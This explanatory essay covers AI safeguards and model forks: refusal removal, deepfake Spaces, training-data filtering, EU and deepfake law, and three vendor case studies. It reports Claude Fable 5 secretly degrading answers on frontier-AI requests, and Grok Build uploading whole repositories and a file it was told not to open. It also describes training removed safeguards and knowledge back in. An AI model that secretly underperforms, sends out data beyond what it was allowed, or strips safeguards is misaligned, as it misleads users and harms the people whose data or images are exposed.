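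The site also runs "Spaces", demos that let people use a model in a browser. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), investigators monitored requests to Spaces, including some they had created. Of these requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. In a separate test described in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven of the nine most popular image-editing Spaces complied with a request to make a woman in an AI-generated picture topless.

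Hugging Face can disable a Space or require a filter, but it can't do anything about a model that somebody has already downloaded. Spaces attract the impulsive users a filter is most likely to stop. On July 30, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter asking the company what immediate and long-term steps it would take.

10a Labs reports that the profile and models of the redistributor Triangle104 "have been removed", but does not say who removed them or why. The owner may have deleted the account, so the removal is weak evidence of enforcement, and copies of the models remain elsewhere. Hugging Face could probably slow the spread of new models without safeguards by closing the largest redistributors' accounts, but closing some of them would also remove thousands of ordinary models.

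### Copyright notices after the Claude Code leak

After the source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects hosts from liability if they promptly remove material that a copyright owner identifies. Anthropic had a simpler claim than most vendors because it had never licensed the code for copying.

TechCrunch reported in April that GitHub had taken down about 8,100 repositories in response to the notice. These included ordinary forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. The forks contained none of the leaked code, but GitHub removed them because the leaked copy belonged to the same fork network. Anthropic called this an accident and withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 of its forks. GitHub then restored the others.

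Developers had reason to worry about such mistakes even before the leak. In 2020 a notice from the US recording industry led GitHub to remove youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos. GitHub restored it after protests and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar notices. But Gorwa and Veale point out that developers must reveal their identity to contest a notice, which anonymous developers may not want to do.

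Copyright notices also work less well against rewrites. Anthropic would have had a weaker case against claw-code, a rewrite in another language, than against a direct copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, so removing the refusal makes that knowledge available again. If the developer instead filters the dangerous material out of the training data, the person who modifies the model has to find the material and train the model on it, which takes computing power and some expertise.

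O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they removed text related to biological threats from the training data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in some versions a second program selected which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss in the models' ability on unrelated subjects.

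The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biothreat text. Safeguards added after the main training have typically failed within a few dozen steps of this kind of attack. The filtered models resisted it substantially for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the alternatives. That was about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion tokens in the original training, so a well-funded group with the right documents could train them for longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for information that is hard to obtain elsewhere.

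Later work supports filtering dangerous material out of training data. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities, and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, then fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible. The fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk threshold in biology, though this does not show how much the filtering contributed.

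Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed much less hacking ability than the new model had gained. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and anyone with suitable data can now try to train the missing skills back in.

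Filtering also removes knowledge that some legitimate users need. The vendor makes that choice for everyone who builds on the model, and a security researcher or vaccine developer cannot restore the knowledge by changing a setting. They may be able to supply it in the prompt, which is less convenient but often good enough. People who want to use a model for harm can choose one whose vendor did not filter, so the protection depends partly on what competing vendors do.

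### When does someone who changes a model become its provider?

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model several duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the duties then cover only the modification.

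People who remove refusals come nowhere near that limit. For the same model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens used in training. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on 10 million to stop it refusing:

15 trillion ÷ 3 = 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit

5 trillion ÷ 10 million = 500,000

The hobbyist would have to do 500,000 times as much training to count as a provider, and abliteration requires no retraining at all. The rule spares small developers from paperwork meant for large companies, but it is based on the size of a change rather than how dangerous the change is.

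The Act has different rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Someone who substantially modifies one, or turns another system into one, can become its provider regardless of how much computing power they use. That could apply to a company that puts a model stripped of its safeguards in a hiring tool, but not to a hobbyist who only uploads the model.

The Act does not clearly cover hosting sites either. Gorwa and Veale note that sites such as Hugging Face are neither developers nor users under its definitions, although regulators can use more general powers to order them to remove dangerous products.

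### Laws on sexual deepfakes and watermarks

Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly punish people who make or share the images. Fewer apply to the people who make the tools.

| Law | What it covers | Does it apply to someone who removes a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes; websites must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Only if they publish such images |
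| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in England and Wales | Creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent, or asking somebody else to | Only if they create or request such images |
| British crime and policing legislation introduced in 2025 | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying image generators for child sexual abuse material | Yes, if they adapt a tool for that purpose |
| California AI Transparency Act | Hidden labels in images, video and audio from large AI providers | Indirectly, through the provider's licence |

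The measure in the third row comes closest to banning a kind of fork, but whether it applies depends on what the tool is for. Someone who removes a general nudity filter has not necessarily adapted a program to produce child abuse images, even if other people then use it that way. Britain and the EU have also moved toward banning "nudify" apps that work on adults. Such a ban could be enforced against commercial websites that do not depend on forks, if authorities can find the operators.

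Digital rights groups have raised concerns about free expression under the US approach, warning that the 48-hour deadline encourages websites to delete lawful material instead of investigating each complaint. But with a slower process, a picture of a victim can spread before anyone acts.

California's law is unusual because it explicitly addresses the removal of a safeguard. A large provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the system's ability to add hidden labels. It must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability. From January 2027, hosting sites also must not knowingly offer systems that don't add the labels.

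This conflicts with ordinary open-source licences, which developers cannot revoke. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs oppose the law. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, considers it good on balance and accuses the companies of resisting work that would benefit their users. Even without this conflict, a provider could revoke a licence only from someone it can identify, and many people who modify models publish under pseudonyms. The duty on hosting sites will probably matter more, because they can take down an unlabelled system without knowing who made it.

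## Do forks change what vendors ship?

The possibility of a fork gives users some leverage, but it is rarely the main reason an AI vendor reverses a decision. In three disputes between 2022 and 2026, complaints explain more of what the vendors did than forks do, and in two of the disputes users had no fork to move to. Many users did avoid Stable Diffusion 2.0, mostly by staying on an older version, but the safeguard they avoided protected other people.

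### Exit, voice and the threat of a fork

In his 1970 book on how customers respond when a firm's product gets worse, Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". He argued that voice can complement exit and sometimes works better.

Hirschman's later article named after the book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), suggested when customers would leave and when they would protest. If a food product tastes worse, they tend to switch brands, but if it becomes a health hazard, they tend to protest, partly because campaigning for the public good can be rewarding in itself. A firm also learns more from complaints, because a customer who leaves silently doesn't explain why. The firm may not notice the loss if its rivals' unhappy customers are arriving at the same rate.

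Exit can also weaken voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways, which performed badly despite competition from trucks. The customers most likely to complain had quickly switched to trucks, and the subsidised managers did not much mind losing them. Similarly, if the developers who care most about an agent's logs all move to a patched version, the vendor may hear fewer complaints about the official one.

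A fork is an unusual kind of exit because users can leave the vendor's version and keep most of the product. Some open-source developers think this option restrains a project's leaders even when nobody uses it. *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of *Producing OSS*, Karl Fogel's guide to running open-source projects, compares a leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy the whole territory and move to the copy. Fogel writes that revolts are rare "because the dictator compromises first". Nadia Asparouhova, who writes about open source, observes that major political forks have become less common but still considers the right to fork critical "as an implied threat".

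This claim is hard to test. If the threat of a fork works, no fork appears, and an observer can't easily tell whether the project's leader feared a fork or found the complaints persuasive. Fogel also had in mind projects whose developers could take their work elsewhere. Most users of a company's AI tool contribute no code, so the threat would work on the company only if it had something else to lose.

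### What the threat depends on

For the threat to restrain a vendor, five things have to be true, and the vendor has to expect them to be true:

1. Users notice the change.
2. They hold the part of the tool that changed.
3. Somebody can build and maintain an alternative.
4. Enough users would move to it.
5. The vendor would lose by it.

Anyone could see that Claude Code had stopped showing file names, but finding out what a program sends over the network takes some skill. Once one researcher has done so, everyone else can read about it. Users therefore often learn of a change eventually, though it may have done harm by then.

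The second premise fails for anything server-side. Frey and Schneider (2020) argue in *Effective Voice* that online communities give people many chances to express themselves but generally no direct control over policy. Similarly, users of a hosted model can object, but the vendor decides what to change.

Whether somebody can maintain an alternative depends on what the vendor released. A patched coding agent needs regular work, whereas users of an open-weight model can keep running the previous version without building anything.

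Research on defaults gives reason to doubt that many people would switch to a fork. Ruohonen (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, some of which claim that some or most people never change them. In one, 83.2% of students had not changed their passwords. People may keep a default because they don't know how to change it, put off changing it, fear breaking something, or take it as a recommendation. But Ruohonen warns that robust evidence supports few of these claims, and cites a study in which people often changed their wireless network settings.

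According to *Influencing Software Usage*, the browser company Netscape reported in the 1990s that 40% of visitors to its website came because they had not changed their default home page. This is not the share of all Netscape users who kept the default, because people who had chosen another home page had less reason to visit the site and many of them were not counted.

Technical users override defaults that get in their way. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) found that 14.48% of the customisations in its data did this. A common one hides the long banner that the video program ffmpeg prints each time it runs. The figure counts customisations, not people, but it is consistent with most Claude Code users having skipped or relaxed approval prompts at some point. Because prompts interrupt people repeatedly and a missing log doesn't, users are probably more likely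 to leave a vendor's default alone when it removes oversight than when it adds a restriction.

Installing a fork also takes more effort than changing a setting. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of a tool's users hear about a change, half of those dislike it, and one in ten of those who dislike it would install a fork:

20% × 50% × 10% = 1% of users

A vendor could easily live with that, unless the 1% included its largest customers or its most influential critics.

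A vendor may not lose anything even if users do move to a fork. Someone who runs a fork of Claude Code but still uses Claude still pays Anthropic for the model. Anthropic would lose revenue if that person switched to a rival's model, but they don't need a fork to do that. A company that gives its weights away loses no sales when users stay on an old version, though it may lose attention and the add-ons that volunteers write.

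### Stable Diffusion 2.0: users kept the old version

In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, wanted to prevent people from using the model to make images of child abuse. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as saying, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." Some users called the filtering censorship. A community called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for unrestricted models, and Mostaque pointed out that people could train the missing content back in.

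The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made it harder to generate people. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI announced version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter and gave the reason as "We listened to our users". The new filter still removed adult content but wrongly discarded fewer other pictures.

Many users never moved to Stable Diffusion 2. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that version 1.5 still had over 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues searched Civitai for three terms associated with sexual images. They got 128 results for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023.

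They see this as evidence that filtering the training data reduces sexual uses. Their count of modified models supports that, but also suggests that people disliked version 2 for other reasons:

| | Models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per ordinary model | Implied number of ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 76,000 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 28,000 |

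Version 2 had only about 1% as many ordinary models as version 1, so people avoided it for harmless pictures too. The filter's effect on pictures of people may be one cause. Another is that Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets prompts, and the new one recognized fewer artists and celebrities. Fortune (2022) wrote that it was reasonable to assume the company made the artist and celebrity changes partly to avoid lawsuits, though Mostaque denied deliberately removing artists. Version 1 also had a head start in add-ons. The lower ratio of sexual to ordinary models is better evidence of the filter's effect than the 128 search results.

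User complaints are the most likely reason Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.1, since the company itself credited its users. Those complaints had more influence because users could keep running the earlier model they already had on their own computers. The press reported the accusations of censorship, but there is no evidence that the coverage added to the pressure. OpenAI and Midjourney faced the same accusations and didn't offer what the protesters wanted, so Stability AI's main competitor was its own earlier model.

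Kamachee and colleagues think that Stability AI resumed training on sexual images with SDXL after the backlash. If so, this would be the clearest example of a vendor weakening a safeguard because users left. But SDXL's technical report doesn't describe how the company handled such images, so neither the reversal nor the reason for it is certain.

### Claude Fable 5: limits that no fork could reach

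When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, critics found an unusual safeguard in its system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety. If Fable detected a request for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them, it would give a weaker answer without telling the user. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

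Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". Lambert also thought the measure looked more like a way to protect Anthropic's market position than a safety policy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, told followers that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power.

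Within two days, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user, as already happened with requests about cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard in the first place. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer requests. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction, since researchers still couldn't use Fable for that work.

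No fork could have removed these limits, because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. Users might not have noticed the limits if Anthropic had not disclosed them. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable's full abilities or a lesser model's.

The timing suggests that complaints were the main cause of the change. They began on social media within hours of the release. Goldman notes that they came from the company's usual critics, but also from former employees and from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Anthropic announced the change in statements to Fortune and Wired, so reporters' questions may have hastened it.

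Two days was too little time for many customers to leave, and nobody has published figures on cancellations, but Anthropic may have feared losing customers. Lambert wrote that the dispute had motivated colleagues who were building open models, and the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. Its public explanation doesn't show how much either consideration mattered.

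### Grok Build: the code came after the fix

Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, uploaded far more data than it needed. A researcher known as cereblab published an analysis of its network traffic on July 12, 2026. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) describes a test on a 12 GB project whose files the model never read. The agent exchanged about 192 KB with the model but sent 5.10 GiB, roughly 28,000 times as much, to xAI's cloud storage through a separate channel. From one intercepted upload, cereblab recovered a file that the agent had been explicitly told not to open.

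The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. One user who had started it in their home folder reported seeing it upload their documents, photos and password manager's database.

xAI responded quickly. It says that it turned off data retention by default from July 12, and Noqta (2026) dates the end of the uploads to July 13. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded. By July 15 the company had also published the agent's source code under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found remnants of the upload code, apparently disabled.

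Outsiders can use the published code to check what the agent does on a user's computer, but not whether xAI deleted the files on its servers. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) points out that developers might need to replace any passwords and keys in their projects.

xAI published the source only after the uploads stopped, so forks cannot have caused the change. A protest led to the release, which made forking possible. Users can now maintain a version without the upload code, which gives xAI more reason to avoid a similar mistake.

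The company attributed the new retention default to user feedback, which Cereblab's measurements probably made much harder to dismiss. The Hacker News and Axios published their stories on July 14, after the uploads had reportedly stopped. They therefore did not cause the first fix, but they may have encouraged the later steps.

Competition is a more plausible reason for publishing the code. xAI boasted that Grok Build "goes beyond other major coding products to protect user privacy", and developers could easily switch to a rival agent. Willison presumed that the company wanted to regain trust. It may also have feared lawsuits over customers' code. xAI made all these changes within a few days and has not explained how it weighed these pressures, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

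### People who never chose the tool

The conditions for a fork to discipline a vendor came closest to holding for Stable Diffusion:

| Premise | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Claude Fable 5 | Grok Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users noticed | Yes, from the pictures | Yes, because Anthropic disclosed the limits | Yes, after a researcher examined the traffic |
| They held the part that changed | Yes, including the earlier weights | No | They had the program, but not its source |
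| Somebody could maintain an alternative | The old version needed little upkeep | Only by offering a different model | Only by offering a different agent, until xAI published the code |
| Enough users would move | Many stayed on the old version | Unknown | Unknown |
| The vendor would lose | Attention and add-ons | Possibly customers and reputation | Possibly customers and reputation |

But Stable Diffusion's users preferred an alternative that lacked the safeguard. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child-safety organisation Thorn reported that version 1.5 remained the most popular base model among offenders dedicated to the sexual abuse of children.

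A serious objection to relying on forks as a check is that the people harmed may not be the vendor's customers. Hirschman expected safety problems to lead customers to complain, which he called "voice", but in his example of unsafe cars, the customers are in danger themselves. A woman whose photo a stranger turns into a fake nude is not a customer of the image generator, so she can't take her business elsewhere, and the vendor loses no sale by ignoring her complaint.

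She may not be able to get the tool withdrawn either. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) collected 4,216 working links to models that users of the forum 4chan had shared or recommended in guides. Publishers had described 1,451 of these models as "NSFW". Most of the fine-tuned models targeted female celebrities. These models were hard to remove permanently, so the researchers recommend that hosting sites focus on stopping harmful models before they are published.

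Even the possibility of a fork can weaken protection for other people. The leaders of the face-swapping project rejected a filter partly because they feared that users would move to a fork without one. As Fogel's argument predicts, the leaders compromised before anyone left, but the people who might appear in the videos went without the filter's protection.

Pressure from users therefore works best for safeguards that protect users. Grok Build's customers, for example, wanted to keep their own files private. But the same pressure tends to weaken a nudity filter. Fable 5 is harder to classify because Anthropic said it wanted to protect the public from a faster, less careful AI race, while Howard thought the restriction made the public less safe by concentrating power.

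Central control can also fail to protect third parties. In late December 2025, people began using the image-editing feature of xAI's Grok to sexualise pictures of others without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Grok was a closed model running on xAI's own servers, and people did this without a fork. Vendors of open models often neglect these risks too. None of the developers of ten popular open-weight video generators reported testing whether fine-tuning would let their model produce sexual content.

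The reply shows that a vendor with full control may not use it well, but not that forks are harmless. xAI could change Grok for every user at once, but nobody can do that for Stable Diffusion 1.5. OpenAI kept its 2022 image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers and filtered both the training data and the output. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people successfully used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Central control can therefore protect third parties if the vendor is willing to use it.

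Even a removable filter gives third parties some protection. Kamachee and colleagues note that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this to online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though pirated copies remained available. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal alternative and may keep looking.

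Laws can give vendors a reason to consider people who aren't their customers. An Arkansas law passed in April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Victims still depend on the attorney general to bring the case, but the vendor can be sued even if all its users are satisfied.
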